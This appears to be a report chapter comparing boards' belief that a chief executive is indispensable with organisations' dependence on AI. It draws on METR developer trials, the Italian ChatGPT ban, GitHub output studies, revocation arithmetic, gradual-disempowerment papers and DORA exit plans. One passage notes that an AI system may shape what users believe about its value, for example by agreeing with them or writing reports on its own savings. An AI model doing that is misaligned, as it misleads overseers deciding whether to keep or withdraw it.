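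Directors also get little chance to learn from their mistakes. If they keep a mediocre chief executive, they never see what a better one would have achieved. If they dismiss a good one after a bad year and the business recovers, as it would have anyway, they will probably conclude that they were right. Dismissals are also rare, so many directors must have little experience of them.

The studies of deaths come closest to testing what directors believe, because they show how companies fared when they had to find a new chief executive. At listed American companies, profits hardly changed on average, so the successors did about as well as the people they replaced. Directors could still be right that only three or four people could do the job, since a board needs only one of them, but the result is hard to reconcile with the fear that a typical listed company would suffer badly under anyone else.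 However, most of those companies were far smaller than the ones whose directors Stanford surveyed, and the chief executives who died were often old. The Norwegian results give directors of young companies still run by a founder much more reason for fear.

Directors of established companies probably overestimate how much a company loses when its chief executive leaves, but the direct evidence is limited. Surveys of belief have asked questions whose answers no study can check, and evidence from how boards act doesn't separate belief from other motives. There is much better evidence that boards keep some leaders too long than that they do so because they think those leaders are indispensable.

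### Other reasons for keeping a leader

A board can keep a chief executive for reasons that have little to do with what the company would lose if the executive left. Whatever the reason, its directors may well say that the executive is indispensable.

| Reason | What directors think the company would lose | What might change their decision |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Honest overestimation | A lot | Evidence about how well others could do the job |
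| Loyalty | Perhaps very little | Leaving the decision to directors without personal ties |
| Fear of blame | Often they are unsure | Less personal risk if a reasonable choice turns out badly |
| The leader's power over the board | Perhaps nothing | More votes for independent shareholders |

Taylor counts loyalty as a form of entrenchment, since it protects the leader at shareholders' expense. But loyal directors choose to keep their leader. When a founder holds most of the votes, directors may be unable to dismiss the founder even if they are convinced that the founder is replaceable.

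Some evidence suggests that directors fear blame. In a survey that Jenter describes in *CEO Compensation*, 67% of directors said they would sacrifice shareholder value to avoid controversy over pay. They might behave differently over a dismissal, but their answer shows that many directors will knowingly accept a loss to shareholders to avoid criticism. A board seldom attracts publicity by keeping a mediocre chief executive, but its mistake is obvious if it dismisses one and chooses someone worse.

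The same fear can push a board the other way. Shareholders who are angry about a bad year may demand a dismissal even if the chief executive did not cause the losses. Fisman and colleagues (2014), in *Governance and CEO Turnover*, distinguish between protecting the chief executive from the board and protecting the board from shareholders, and find evidence that the second can improve decisions about whom to fire. They also cite an earlier review by Jenter and Kanaan, who concluded that boards make systematic mistakes when they judge how far a chief executive is responsible for performance. More pressure from shareholders could therefore lead a reluctant board to dismiss more chief executives without making better decisions about whom to dismiss.

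A board could learn about its own motives by asking each director, separately and in writing, who could take over and how much the company would lose in the first two years. Directors who expect a small loss but still oppose any change must have another reason. Those who expect a large loss can say what it consists of, and the board can then check whether a deputy already knows the customers or the lenders. In an article about Nguyen and Nielsen's research, Cambridge Judge Business School advises companies to have good deputies who can take over, so that shareholders don't depend on the fate of one person. Preparing deputies would reduce the real loss from a departure, and watching them at work would help directors estimate it more accurately.

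## How much people think they depend on AI, and what losing it does

People who use AI at work every day have beliefs about what they would lose without it, just as directors do about their chief executive. The beliefs about AI are easier to test, because researchers can take an AI tool away for one task and give it back for the next. Most of the evidence comes from programmers, who adopted AI early and whose work leaves detailed public records.

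As with leaders, the effect of losing an AI system depends on the alternative. When a company withdraws one, its staff may switch to a similar system from another supplier, do the work themselves or leave it undone.

### Developers who thought AI had made them faster

In early 2025 METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems, compared what programmers believed about AI with what it did for them. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) describes the trial, in which 16 experienced developers completed 246 real tasks on large software projects they had worked on for an average of five years.

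1. Each developer listed tasks that needed doing, such as bugs to fix, and forecast how long each would take with AI and without it.
2. A simulated coin toss decided for each task whether the developer could use AI.
3. If it allowed AI, the developer could use any AI tool, or none. Most used Cursor Pro, a code editor with built-in AI, and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet models. If it did not, the developer could still use a search engine.
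4. The developers reported how long each task took, and most of them recorded their screens.
5. After the study they estimated how much AI had changed the time they needed.

The table shows what each estimate would mean for a task that takes an hour without AI.

| | Change in time with AI | The one-hour task takes |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Forecast by economists | −39% | 37 minutes |
| Forecast by machine-learning experts | −38% | 37 minutes |
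| Forecast by the developers | −24% | 46 minutes |
| Developers' estimate afterwards | −20% | 48 minutes |
| Measured | +19% | 71 minutes |

The developers thought AI had cut the time their tasks took by a fifth, but the tasks took 19% longer with it. On these figures, the tasks would have taken 16% less time without AI (1 ÷ 1.19 = 0.84). The size of the slowdown is uncertain, with a margin of error from 2% to 39%, but even the low end is far from the speedup they believed in.

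They could tell long tasks from short ones. Their forecasts correlated fairly well with the actual times, at 0.64 for tasks with AI and 0.59 for tasks without it. But they were wrong about whether AI would shorten or lengthen the work.

AI may have changed how the work felt. With AI, developers spent less time writing code and looking for information, and more time writing instructions, waiting for answers and checking them. They accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions. Some said working with AI took less effort, and someone who finds a task easier could well conclude that it was also quicker. But Becker and colleagues found no clear evidence that developers had accepted slower work because it was easier.

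The result applies to people who know their project very well. The projects had over a million lines of code on average, and the slowdown was greater on tasks the developers were more familiar with. Becker and colleagues warn against generalising from it, and say that AI could still save a lot of time on small new projects or unfamiliar code. The tools are also out of date, so the trial can't show whether today's systems slow anyone down. It is still good evidence that experienced users can be badly wrong about what an AI system does for them.

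### Developers who would not work without AI

METR (2026) started a second trial in August 2025 with newer tools. Ten of the original developers and 47 new ones worked on more than 800 tasks. AI reduced the time per task by an estimated 18% for the returning developers and 4% for the new ones. The margins of error run from a 38% reduction to a 9% increase for the returning developers, and from a 15% reduction to a 9% increase for the new ones, so AI may have made no difference for either group.

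METR considers even these figures unreliable, mainly because a growing number of developers refused to take part. They did not want to do half their work without AI, although the study paid $50 an hour and let developers choose their tasks. Between 30% and 50% of participants said they had held back some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI. Some were also less likely to finish the tasks they had to do without AI, and one finished none of them.

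In an invented example, a developer has ten tasks that each take 100 minutes without AI. AI saves 5 minutes on each of seven tasks and 60 minutes on each of the other three, which cuts the total from 1,000 minutes to 785, a saving of 21.5%. If the developer keeps those three out of the trial, the measured saving is only 5%.

Researchers who study dismissals face the same problem, because boards rarely dismiss a chief executive they think they can't do without. Because of this problem, METR believes its estimates are probably too low, and that AI was saving developers more time in early 2026 than a year before. But it bases that belief partly on conversations with developers, whose estimates had been wrong in the first trial. METR also cut participants' pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably discouraged some developers from taking part, whatever they thought of AI.

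The selection had already begun in the first trial, where one participant recalls, in *I was one of the developers in the @METR_Evals study. Some thoughts*, holding back tasks that seemed too important or daunting to risk having to do without AI. The measured slowdown of 19% may therefore exclude some of the work where AI helped most. The participant could accept that AI had slowed their work at the time, but found this much harder to believe of later models.

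A developer's refusal to work without AI shows that they value it, but not how much less they would get done without it. They may reasonably prefer AI because it makes work easier, even if it makes work no faster. One of the original developers, asked to return for the second trial, was torn because they wanted to help but "I really like using AI!" When staff say they can't work without a tool, their employer can't tell from this how much they would lose in output and how much in comfort. METR thinks such refusals affected only a minority of developers and tasks, though these may well have been the ones for which AI mattered most.

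### What users say they would give up

METR (2026) also surveyed 349 technical workers, including software engineers, academics and company founders, in early 2026. The median respondent said that AI had tripled the speed of their work. When METR asked about value instead of speed, the median respondent said their work was worth between 1.4 and 2 times what it would have been without AI, depending on how the question was worded.

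Speed and value differ because people do different things when they have AI. A researcher might use it to build an interactive display of some data in an hour instead of a week. That is an enormous gain in speed, but if the display hardly matters to the project, the researcher would lose little by not having it. If AI multiplies the value of someone's work by m, then

share of the value lost without AI = 1 − 1/m.

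Values of 1.4 and 2 correspond to losses of 29% and 50%. Someone who used the threefold speedup instead would expect to lose 67%.

In one question, METR asked respondents how many copies of themselves, with the same skills and knowledge but no AI, their team would have to hire to replace them. This is close to what a board needs to ask about its chief executive, because it specifies the alternative. Directors who credited their chief executive with 40% of performance were answering a question that did not specify one. But METR's alternative is having no AI at all, and a company that loses one supplier's system can often buy another's, so its loss could be much smaller than the answers suggest.

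METR gives several reasons to doubt the answers. Its own staff, who knew about the first trial, reported smaller gains than any other group it looked at. Seven respondents claimed at least tenfold gains in value on two or more questions. METR could inspect published work by two of them and was confident that both had overstated the gain. Only about 2% of the people METR emailed responded, and those with strong opinions about AI may have been more likely to respond.

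The median respondent also said they would give up 29% of their salary to keep AI for a month. That agrees with the lowest estimate of the gain in value, but METR calls the evidence weak. It had an AI model guess each person's salary from their employer and location, and by those guesses some respondents would have given up more than they earned. Employees also have little reason to pay for something that mainly benefits their employer. METR suggests repeating the question with a real chance that respondents will lose access for a month. Respondents would then have to take it seriously, and if METR also recorded the work of those who lost access, it could compare what they expected with what happened.

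### Shares of code and finished software

Companies often describe their use of AI by the share of work it does. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that by May 2026 its model Claude was writing more than 80% of the code the company added to its software, up from a low single-digit percentage before February 2025. According to HotHardware's *Claude Is Rapidly Building Its Own AI Successor*, a typical Anthropic engineer was adding eight times as much code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Anthropic acknowledges that counting lines of code almost certainly exaggerates the productivity gain.

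Anthropic would not necessarily lose 80% of its output without Claude, because its engineers wrote nearly all the code themselves until 2025 and could presumably write much of it again. The share also doesn't measure how useful the code is. *AI and jobs. A review of theory, estimates, and evidence* (2025) reports an estimate that AI helped to write about 30% of the functions (small units of code) that American developers contributed at the end of 2024. The same research linked AI to an increase in output of only 2.4%, measured in commits (sets of changes that developers save to a project).

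A large increase in coding activity can also lead to a much smaller increase in finished software. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code. They matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similar developer from the same week a year earlier. The table gives the combined effect of three kinds of tool: software that completes code as the developer types, AI agents that write code alongside the developer, and agents that work on their own.

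| Stage of the work | After adopting the tools, as a multiple of the level without them |
| --- | --- |
| Lines of code | 17.3 |
| Files changed | 3.9 |
| Commits | 2.8 |
| Pull requests (changes proposed for a project) | 2.5 |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 |
| Releases (versions ready for users) | 1.3 |

MIT Sloan's report on the research quotes a professor who hears of people doing in minutes what used to take a day. That may be true of writing code, but someone still has to check the code and decide whether to release it. Demirer and colleagues also looked at four large app stores and found that many new apps had appeared since mid-2025, but total use of new apps had not increased. The apps may have been poor, or users may not have found them yet.

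These are not experimental results. A developer may adopt a new tool just as a busy project begins, in which case part of the increase would have happened anyway. Demirer and colleagues matched developers on how active they had been in the previous 12 weeks and, as a check, ran the same analysis on tools that do not use AI. They could judge the quality of the software only indirectly and had no data on programs that companies write for their own use.

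Even if AI caused the entire 30% increase in releases, that figure doesn't measure what a company would lose by withdrawing the tools. Demirer and colleagues explain the falling multiples with a model in which people at each stage work on what the previous stage produces. The model's main quantity is the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily one input can replace another. They estimate it at 0.25, which is low, so more code is of little use without more human effort to deal with it.

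A simplified version with one stage, and equal weight on code and human effort, is

output = (½ × code⁻³ + ½ × effort⁻³)^(−1/3).

The exponent is −3 because the elasticity is 0.25, and 1 − 1/0.25 = −3. Code, effort and output are all set to 1 before AI arrives. If AI raises the amount of code to 2.8 and effort stays the same, output rises to 1.24. Even unlimited code would raise it only to 1.26. How much output is lost when AI is withdrawn then depends on what the staff do next.

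| After the withdrawal | Code | Output | Loss |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Staff switch to a slightly weaker AI system | 2.5 | 1.23 | Less than 1% |
| Staff write as much code as before they had AI | 1 | 1 | 19% |
| Staff write half as much code as before they had AI | 0.5 | 0.61 | 51% |

The numbers are invented, apart from the elasticity and the factor of 2.8, but all three cases could follow from the same increase in activity. The last case could occur if the company has dismissed programmers or those who remain are out of practice. It would then lose far more by giving up AI than it gained by adopting it. A company that can easily buy another system would lose almost nothing by giving up its current one, even if AI writes most of its code.

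### Italy without ChatGPT

Studying people who lost access to AI involuntarily avoids much of the selection bias that spoiled METR's second trial. On 1 April 2023 the Italian data protection authority blocked ChatGPT, OpenAI's chatbot, for about four weeks over privacy concerns. Economists compared programmers in Italy with programmers in nearby countries before and after the ban, using the same difference-in-differences method as the studies of deaths.

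Within weeks of Italy's ban on ChatGPT, *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2023) reported that the output of Italian developers had fallen by about 50% for two working days and then recovered. But the fall was only in releases, and only among users who had named a company or other organisation on their profile. These users normally made a release on 2.4% of days, and the ban lowered that by 1.2 percentage points. The paper examined four measures of activity in two groups of users, and this was the only clear change. If the eight tests were independent and the ban had no effect, the chance of at least one such result would be about a third.

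*The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2024) replaces their first version. It covers over 36,000 users and compares the four working days after the ban with the same four weekdays a week earlier. It found no significant change in overall output. On an average day 23% of users produced something, and the ban's estimated effect on that figure, within the margin of error, ranges from a fall of about 4% to a rise of about 9%. However, users became about a third less likely to close an issue, a routine activity that means marking a reported problem as resolved.

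Less experienced users produced more without ChatGPT, and project owners accepted more of their proposed changes. Kreitmeir and Raschky suggest that these users had trouble spotting ChatGPT's mistakes, or that it had distracted them. If so, losing ChatGPT helped them, as losing a badly chosen chief executive would help a firm. The evidence is rather thin, because the economists counted anyone who had joined GitHub in 2017 or later as less experienced, and the effect faded within days.

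In *Beyond Code*, Bonabi, Bana and colleagues (2025) followed 88,022 developers in Italy, France and Portugal for much longer, from eight weeks before the four-week ban until four weeks after it ended.

| Study | Period of the ban | Change in Italy |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Kreitmeir and Raschky, first version | First two working days | Releases down about 50% in one group, with no clear change in other measures |
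| Kreitmeir and Raschky, later version | First four working days | No clear change in overall output |
| Bonabi and colleagues | All four weeks | Productivity down 6.4% |

Bonabi and colleagues argue that four days is too short, because developers design, write and test software in longer cycles. The objection is sensible, since a programmer who loses ChatGPT on Monday can spend the week on work that doesn't need it. But a longer period also allows more time for something else, such as a public holiday, to affect Italy and not the other two countries. Bonabi and colleagues also measured productivity by new projects, commits and pull requests. Finished software may have suffered less, because commits had only a weak effect on it in the research by Demirer and colleagues.

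Bonabi and colleagues found that less experienced developers gained the most productivity from ChatGPT, whereas Kreitmeir and Raschky found that such developers did better without it. The studies covered different periods and used different measures, which may explain the disagreement, but neither result is secure enough for a company to predict which of its programmers would suffer most from losing ChatGPT.

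Both teams measured the loss of one service while others remained available. Italian programmers could still use GitHub Copilot, an AI tool that completes code, and the chatbots Claude and Bard. They could also get round the ban with a virtual private network (VPN), which hides a user's location, and Google searches for VPNs jumped after the ban. Bonabi and colleagues tested whether such substitution affected their estimate and concluded that it made little difference. If people did switch, the small losses are a fair measure of how indispensable ChatGPT was, because users would also switch after any real withdrawal. But the losses would then understate what Italian programmers would have lost without any AI.

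ChatGPT had been public for only four months at the time, so few people can have reorganised their work around it. It could suggest code but could not carry out long tasks as today's agents do. The ban shows that a country's programmers could lose a new and popular AI tool for a month with modest damage. We can infer little from it about what would happen at a company whose staff had relied on AI agents for years.

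### Outages and daily limits

AI services sometimes fail without warning, so outages should be useful for measuring dependence, though they end quickly and people talk more about how an outage felt than about its effects. NDTV's *Brief Claude AI Outage Led To "90% Productivity Drop In Silicon Valley"* reports that a short failure of Claude on 24 February produced over 4,700 error reports. The 90% in the headline is a start-up founder's claim and expresses a belief about dependence. The error reports show only that many people noticed the failure.

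If the founder was right and a programmer produced 90% less than usual during a one-hour outage, the programmer would lose 0.9 hours of work, or about 11% of an eight-hour day. If the programmer moved an afternoon meeting into that hour and wrote the code in the afternoon, the loss would be close to zero. To measure the loss properly, a researcher would need to compare users of the failed service with users of a rival over the same hours, then follow both groups long enough to see how much of the work they made up.

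Some users temporarily lose access to AI when they reach a daily usage limit. A technology chief at a sports company told The Pragmatic Engineer, a newsletter for software engineers, that staff "having to stop work immediately" at the limit had impressed the finance chief more than any other argument for buying AI tools. But people who know that the AI will be back tomorrow have good reason to wait for it, so a sudden stop, like a chief executive's hospital stay, is weak evidence of how a permanent loss would affect their work.

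### Skills after the AI has gone

People who let AI do part of their work may get worse at doing it themselves, so losing AI could hurt their work more the longer they have used it. Comparing the same people with and without AI can't separate this loss of skill from the help AI gives. For example, a task might take a programmer 100 minutes before they have AI. After a year of using AI, the same task might take 80 minutes with it and 120 without, because the programmer is out of practice. The comparison would show a 40-minute difference, 20 minutes of which is due to lost skill.

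| | Minutes |
| --- | --- |
| Before AI | 100 |
| With AI, a year later | 80 |
| Without AI, a year later | 120 |

A trial at the end of the year would find that AI saves a third of the time, because the work takes 80 minutes with AI and 120 without it. That is the right figure for somebody who is about to lose AI. But the programmer gained only 20 minutes by adopting it and would lose 40 by giving it up. The other 20 minutes arise because using AI made the programmer slower without it, yet the trial would count them as a benefit.

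One developer in METR's second trial compared going back to working without AI with "trying to get across the city walking" after getting used to taking an Uber. The remark could describe a loss of skill or a loss of patience. The difference matters to an employer because a developer who has only lost patience can return to the old speed at once if necessary, while one who has lost skill needs time to relearn the work.

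The Italian ban provides some evidence about learning. Bonabi and colleagues found that when developers lost ChatGPT, their use of programming languages new to them fell by 8.4%, so ChatGPT had apparently helped them try unfamiliar languages. It helped most with languages that were complex, poorly documented or changing fast. Bonabi and colleagues contrast this with earlier concerns, including those of Bastani and colleagues in 2024, that people may rely too heavily on AI or understand the work only superficially.

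Both could be true. A developer who starts using a new programming language with ChatGPT's help can do more while they have it, but may not be able to write the language alone. If they lost access, they might be no worse at their old languages but unable to maintain the code written in the new one. Bonabi and colleagues counted the languages people used, which doesn't show how well they had learned them.

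An employer can check for a loss of skill more easily than a researcher can. A few staff could do a sample of ordinary tasks unaided before the company introduces an AI system, then do similar tasks unaided every few months afterwards. A rise in the time they take or the errors they make would reveal a loss of skill while it was still small. The employer would also need to test some staff who rarely use the system for comparison, because the tasks themselves may become harder.

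## How a mistaken belief in indispensability affects the decision to revoke an AI

To revoke an AI system is to withdraw its authority or stop using it altogether. A company or public body might consider this because the system makes dangerous mistakes, leaks private data or does things nobody authorised. A simple rule is to revoke it when

expected harm of keeping the system > expected loss from replacing it.

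The loss on the right corresponds to a chief executive's indispensability, but the replacement may be another AI system, people or some of both. The harm on the left should be the harm beyond what that replacement would cause. If the present system would cause harm of 50 and its replacement harm of 35, revoking it avoids only 15, which doesn't justify a loss of 20.

### What a trial is worth

Suppose that keeping a system has an expected harm of 50, and that the operator doesn't know how much it depends on the system. Replacing it would cost 20 with a probability of 60%, and 100 with a probability of 40%. The expected loss is

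0.6 × 20 + 0.4 × 100 = 52.

The operator keeps the system because 52 is more than 50, even though replacing it would probably cause a loss of only 20. Suppose the operator can instead withdraw the system for a short trial, which causes a loss of 2 and reveals the true loss from replacing it.

| True loss from replacement | Probability | Cost without a trial | Cost after a trial |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
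| 20 | 60% | 50 (keep) | 20 (revoke) |
| 100 | 40% | 50 (keep) | 50 (keep) |
| Expected cost | | 50 | 32, plus 2 for the trial |

The trial lowers the expected loss from 50 to 34, and it would be worth running as long as the trial itself caused a loss of no more than 18. It helps only when it changes the decision. If the expected harm were 150, the operator should revoke the system whatever the trial found, so a trial would only waste time.

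Real trials give less certain answers. If this one gives the wrong answer one time in five, and the operator revokes the system only when the trial indicates the smaller loss, the expected cost before paying for the trial is

0.48 × 20 + 0.08 × 100 + 0.44 × 50 = 39.6.

Adding the loss from running the trial brings the total to 41.6, still well below 50. If the trial is wrong two times in five, the total is 49.2 and the trial is barely worth running.

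### Two opposite mistakes

An operator can be wrong about its dependence in either direction. In these invented cases the harm of keeping the system is again 50.

| True loss | Believed loss | Decision | Cost of the mistake |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 20 | 100 | Keep | 30 |
| 20 | 40 | Revoke | 0 |
| 100 | 20 | Revoke | 50 |
| 100 | 60 | Keep | 0 |

Misjudging the loss from revoking an AI leads to the wrong decision only when the harm from keeping it falls between the actual loss and the believed loss. An operator that overestimates its dependence on the AI may keep a harmful system running. In METR's first trial, developers thought AI was saving them time when it was slowing them down, which shows how an operator could make this mistake.

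An operator that underestimates its dependence on an AI system may shut the system down abruptly and regret it. A hospital might switch off a system that sorts referrals, expecting clerks to take over, and then discover that the experienced clerks have left and the appointment software can't read a list typed by hand. Managers may have missed this dependence because everything worked while the system was running.

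The hospital would learn of its mistake within days and could perhaps switch the system back on, though a patient whose urgent referral sat in a pile for a week may already be worse off. An operator who keeps a system unnecessarily may never find out that it wasn't needed, like a board that keeps a mediocre leader.

Better information about dependence won't help if the operator doesn't bear the harm. Suppose the operator bears only 15 of the 50 in harm, and its customers or the public bear the rest. The operator will then keep the system even if a trial proves that replacing it would cost just 20. So the decision to keep an AI system, like a board's reluctance to dismiss a chief executive, is weak evidence of what the people in charge believe. Making the operator pay for the harm, or letting a regulator decide whether to keep the system, would help more here than another trial.

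### How far the comparison with chief executives goes

When a chief executive dies, one firm loses one person and keeps its other managers. A supplier that withdraws a popular AI model may remove every copy at once, from every department of every customer. If only one team in a company loses the system, other teams can help it, but if they all lose it, nobody has time to help, and some of the people who used to do the work may have lost the skill or their jobs.

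The customers will also all be looking for a replacement at the same time. This resembles Italy's thin labour markets, where executives' deaths did more damage because successors were scarce. But a good executive can fill only one vacant post, while a rival supplier can run as many copies of its model as its computers can handle.

An AI system may also have a much closer substitute than any leader has. The previous version can probably do most of the same tasks, and staff already know how to use it. The operator can give both versions the same work for a month and compare the results, which no board can do with two candidates for chief executive. But the closest substitute is also the most likely to have the same faults. If the operator revokes a model because its training made it unsafe, an earlier version with similar training may be no better. The replacement could then be a very different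 system or a team of people, and the loss from revoking the model may be much larger.

An AI system can also influence what its users believe about its value. Chief executives have a similar influence, since directors learn much of what they know about a company from them, but an AI system may talk with every employee all day. Someone may even ask it to write the report on how much time it has saved. This can mislead the company even if nobody intends to deceive it, because a system that tends to agree with people will confirm what they already think. The operator should therefore use records of finished work to estimate what it would lose by revoking the system, and have somebody check those records without the system's help.

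| Carries over as | Finding about chief executives | Use in a decision about AI |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Method | The loss from a death depends on the available successors | Name the replacement before estimating the loss |
| Method | Sudden deaths are informative because boards didn't choose them | Choose at random which teams lose the system |
| Method | An average near zero can combine large gains and losses | Measure each kind of work separately |
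| Warning | Boards seldom dismiss leaders they believe they can't do without | Include the systems that staff are most afraid of losing |
| Warning | Deputies may postpone decisions while a leader is in hospital | Don't treat a short outage as a permanent replacement |
| Not at all | Share prices fell when young chief executives died and rose when old ones did | None |
| Not at all | Models assign a certain percentage of the variation in profits to leaders | None |

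The sizes of the losses don't apply to AI systems either. The 1.7-point fall in Danish firms' return on assets reflects how those firms found and prepared new leaders, so it can't be used to estimate what a bank would lose without its fraud-detection system.

### Will AI become harder to withdraw?

The rule so far treats the loss from replacing the system as fixed, but it may grow while the operator delays. If the loss rises from 20 to 60 over three years and the expected harm stays at 50, the right decision changes from revoking the system to keeping it, even though the system is no safer.

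*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) gives reasons to expect such growth throughout society. It argues that people could lose influence over the economy, culture and government without any AI system seizing power. A company that insists on human approval for every decision will lose business to competitors that let AI decide faster, so even cautious managers will feel pressure to delegate.

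People also stop preparing for work they expect AI to take over, which Kulveit and colleagues call anticipatory disinvestment. A student who thinks machines will soon do all translation has little reason to train as a translator, and an agency that thinks so has little reason to train one. Translators may then be scarce even if the machines turn out worse than expected. The shortage makes AI more necessary, which discourages the next group of students.

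Much of the argument by Kulveit and colleagues concerns whether people will remain indispensable. Governments need citizens to work, pay taxes and staff the army and police, which gives citizens some power over their governments. Kulveit and colleagues compare a future government funded by taxes on AI profits with states that live on oil revenue, which can more easily ignore their citizens. If a government no longer needed its citizens, they might find it very hard to have a harmful AI system withdrawn, even if they could still vote.

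They see legal limits on AI mainly as stopgaps. The more value is lost to a limit, the more companies gain by getting round it, and a country that adopts strict limits alone may fall behind the others. They think society could reach a point from which it can't recover, but that intervention is still possible.

This is a chain of plausible incentives, and nobody has measured how strong most of them are. Kulveit and colleagues suggest tracking the proportion of major corporate decisions made mainly by AI and the amount that AI systems spend without supervision. Like the share of a company's code that AI writes, those figures would measure how much people have delegated, but not how hard it would be to take the work back.

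*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) describes the same difficulty within a single organisation. Managers may have the legal right to stop a system and physical access to the machines, yet be unable to stop it in practice because they have no workable alternative. The paper proposes asking whether delegation can actually be reversed, and says that independent fallback systems, experienced staff and rehearsed transitions can keep it reversible.

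Dependence could also affect what governments can do. According to *The Closing Window* (2026), the most visible harms of restraining AI will grow as the economy, the military and ordinary people rely on it more, even if the less visible risks of continuing are larger. Job losses and criminal misuse might offset this by turning the public against AI. The paper argues for restrictions that let people keep using existing systems, which would make restraint much less disruptive because nobody would lose a tool they already have. Such restrictions help against danger from future models but not from one already in use.

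#### Two models of lock-in

*The Human-AI Delegation-Verification Dilemma* (2026) uses a short equation to explain how sensible individual choices could trap a whole group. It adapts a model of technological lock-in by the economist Brian Arthur:

U = P(n) ÷ C + r × n.

U is one person's gain from delegating work to AI, n is the number of people who delegate, P is the quality of the results, and C is the effort required. The formula's last term is the advantage of using what others use, and r sets its size. Quality falls as n rises because errors go unnoticed and people lose the ability to judge the results.

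Invented numbers can illustrate the trap. Let n be the proportion of people who delegate. Someone working alone produces quality of 0.9 with an effort of 1, for a payoff of 0.9. With AI, the effort is 0.5, r is 0.2 and quality is 0.9 − 0.5n. The first person to delegate gets about 1.8, twice as much. When everyone delegates, quality is only 0.4, but the payoff is 0.4 ÷ 0.5 + 0.2 = 1.0, still more than the 0.9 from working alone. Nobody has a reason to stop, although quality has fallen by more than half and other people may bear the consequences.

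The result depends on the numbers. If quality fell to 0.3, the payoff would be 0.8 and some people would go back to working alone, if they still could. A customer who refused to pay for poor work would have the same effect by further lowering the payoff from delegating.

*The enrichment paradox* (2026) models the loss of skill. In the model, human skill collapses once AI capability crosses a threshold, and it doesn't recover when the AI is removed, because people learn at a rate proportional to the skill they still have. If skill grows by 10% a month, for example, people who have kept half of it need a little over 7 months to regain the rest, while people who have kept 1% need about 48. Recovery takes practically forever when almost no skill is left.

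The paper presents this irreversibility as a mathematical result, but it follows from the assumption about learning. Every surgeon and programmer started with no skill and learned from somebody else. A profession can rebuild a lost skill if it has teachers, records or colleagues abroad who still practise it, so the model fits best where AI has displaced everyone who could teach. The paper predicts that skill will fall suddenly as AI improves and return more slowly than it was lost, and researchers could test both predictions. It recommends "fire drills" in which people practise without AI.

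#### The case against a steady slide

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that stories of gradual disempowerment depict society as almost passive. He finds only feedback that makes matters worse in both *Gradual Disempowerment* and a similar scenario by Atoosa Kasirzadeh. He argues that in reality people interpret what is happening to them and organise against it, and that the conflict may slow a technology's spread or reverse it. He adds that people can become attached to a technology, but can also react against one that seems to threaten their freedom.

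This is a good objection to the idea that growing dependence is inevitable, but it is less effective against the claim that such dependence could happen, and Jedlička himself includes lock-in among the social processes that matter. Kulveit and colleagues also consider opposition. They argue that governments could use AI to predict and suppress protest, and that companies could use their growing wealth to influence politics and public opinion. Neither side has evidence about which force would be stronger.

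A backlash might not lead to good decisions about revocation. An angry public might demand that a government switch off a system before anyone has prepared a replacement. If the government complied, it would make the opposite mistake from the one Kulveit and colleagues fear.

### Exit plans for banks and insurers

Financial firms in the European Union already have to prepare for losing an important technology supplier. The Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), *Regulation (EU) 2022/2554* (2022), requires them to be able to leave a contract without disrupting their business, falling short of their regulatory duties or giving clients worse service. They must write exit plans, test them sufficiently, review them periodically, identify alternatives and plan how to move their data (Springlex, 2022). The events they must plan for include poor service, business disruption and the end of a contract,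 as set out in *Managing of ICT third-party risk*, a copy of the rules published by the law firm Hannes Snellman.

Under a supplementary regulation, a firm's policy must require an exit plan for each contract, according to Advisera's *CDR 2024-1773 Article 10*. The plan must be based on plausible scenarios, with a timetable that fits the contract's exit terms, and must allow for a long interruption and for a supplier that ends the contract unexpectedly.

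In July 2025 the European Central Bank issued guidance on renting cloud computing services for the banks it supervises, setting out its expectations under DORA and examples of good practice (ECB, 2025). According to *ECB issues new guidance on outsourcing cloud services*, a summary by the law firm CMS, an exit plan should list the main stages, the tasks and skills needed, and rough estimates of the time and cost, and banks should keep a list of qualified alternative suppliers.

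For an AI system, such a plan would replace a general feeling of dependence with claims that people can check. If the plan lists six employees who can take over credit checks within a month, the company can test this by asking them to do some. The plan's estimates of time and cost belong directly on the right-hand side of the revocation rule.

A plan that nobody has tried is much less useful. RegTech Analyst's *How DORA redefines ICT exit planning for financial firms* reports a warning from Copla, which sells services in this field, that a firm may have every right to end a contract and still be unable to do so in practice. Copla has an interest in saying so, but *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* makes the same point about legal authority. RegTech Analyst also notes that exit planning under DORA applies to services that support critical or important functions. A firm may not notice that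 an AI tool has become critical if employees adopted it gradually.

Even a well-tested plan usually assumes that only one supplier fails. If twenty banks name the same rival model as their alternative, each may pass its own test, but the rival may lack the capacity to serve all twenty. The plans would also be useless if a government withdrew every system of a certain kind.

Preparation costs money, but it can be worth paying for even if the operator never revokes the system. In the earlier example, suppose that a fallback costing 10 would reduce the larger loss from 100 to 30. An operator who runs the trial first, and builds the fallback only if the trial reveals the larger loss, has an expected cost of

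2 + 0.6 × 20 + 0.4 × (10 + 30) = 30,

compared with 34 for the trial alone. This ignores the harm that the system does while the operator is building the fallback, so for a dangerous system it may be better to pay for the fallback in advance.

### Two weeks away from the desk

The Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Guidance on Required Absences from Sensitive Positions* (1996), revised in October 2025, tells American banks to keep employees in sensitive posts, such as traders and people who transfer money, away from their duties for at least two consecutive weeks. This is meant to expose fraud, since the culprit has to be present to hide most frauds. But the bank can also learn from the absence whether it can manage without that employee.

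The bank's rules for an employee's absence would suit a trial withdrawal of AI, and they make a stricter test than a chief executive's hospital stay. Another employee must do the absent person's daily work, so it isn't left until they return. The bank must block the absent employee's remote access, and colleagues may not carry out that person's instructions. The absence must also last long enough for all pending transactions to clear.

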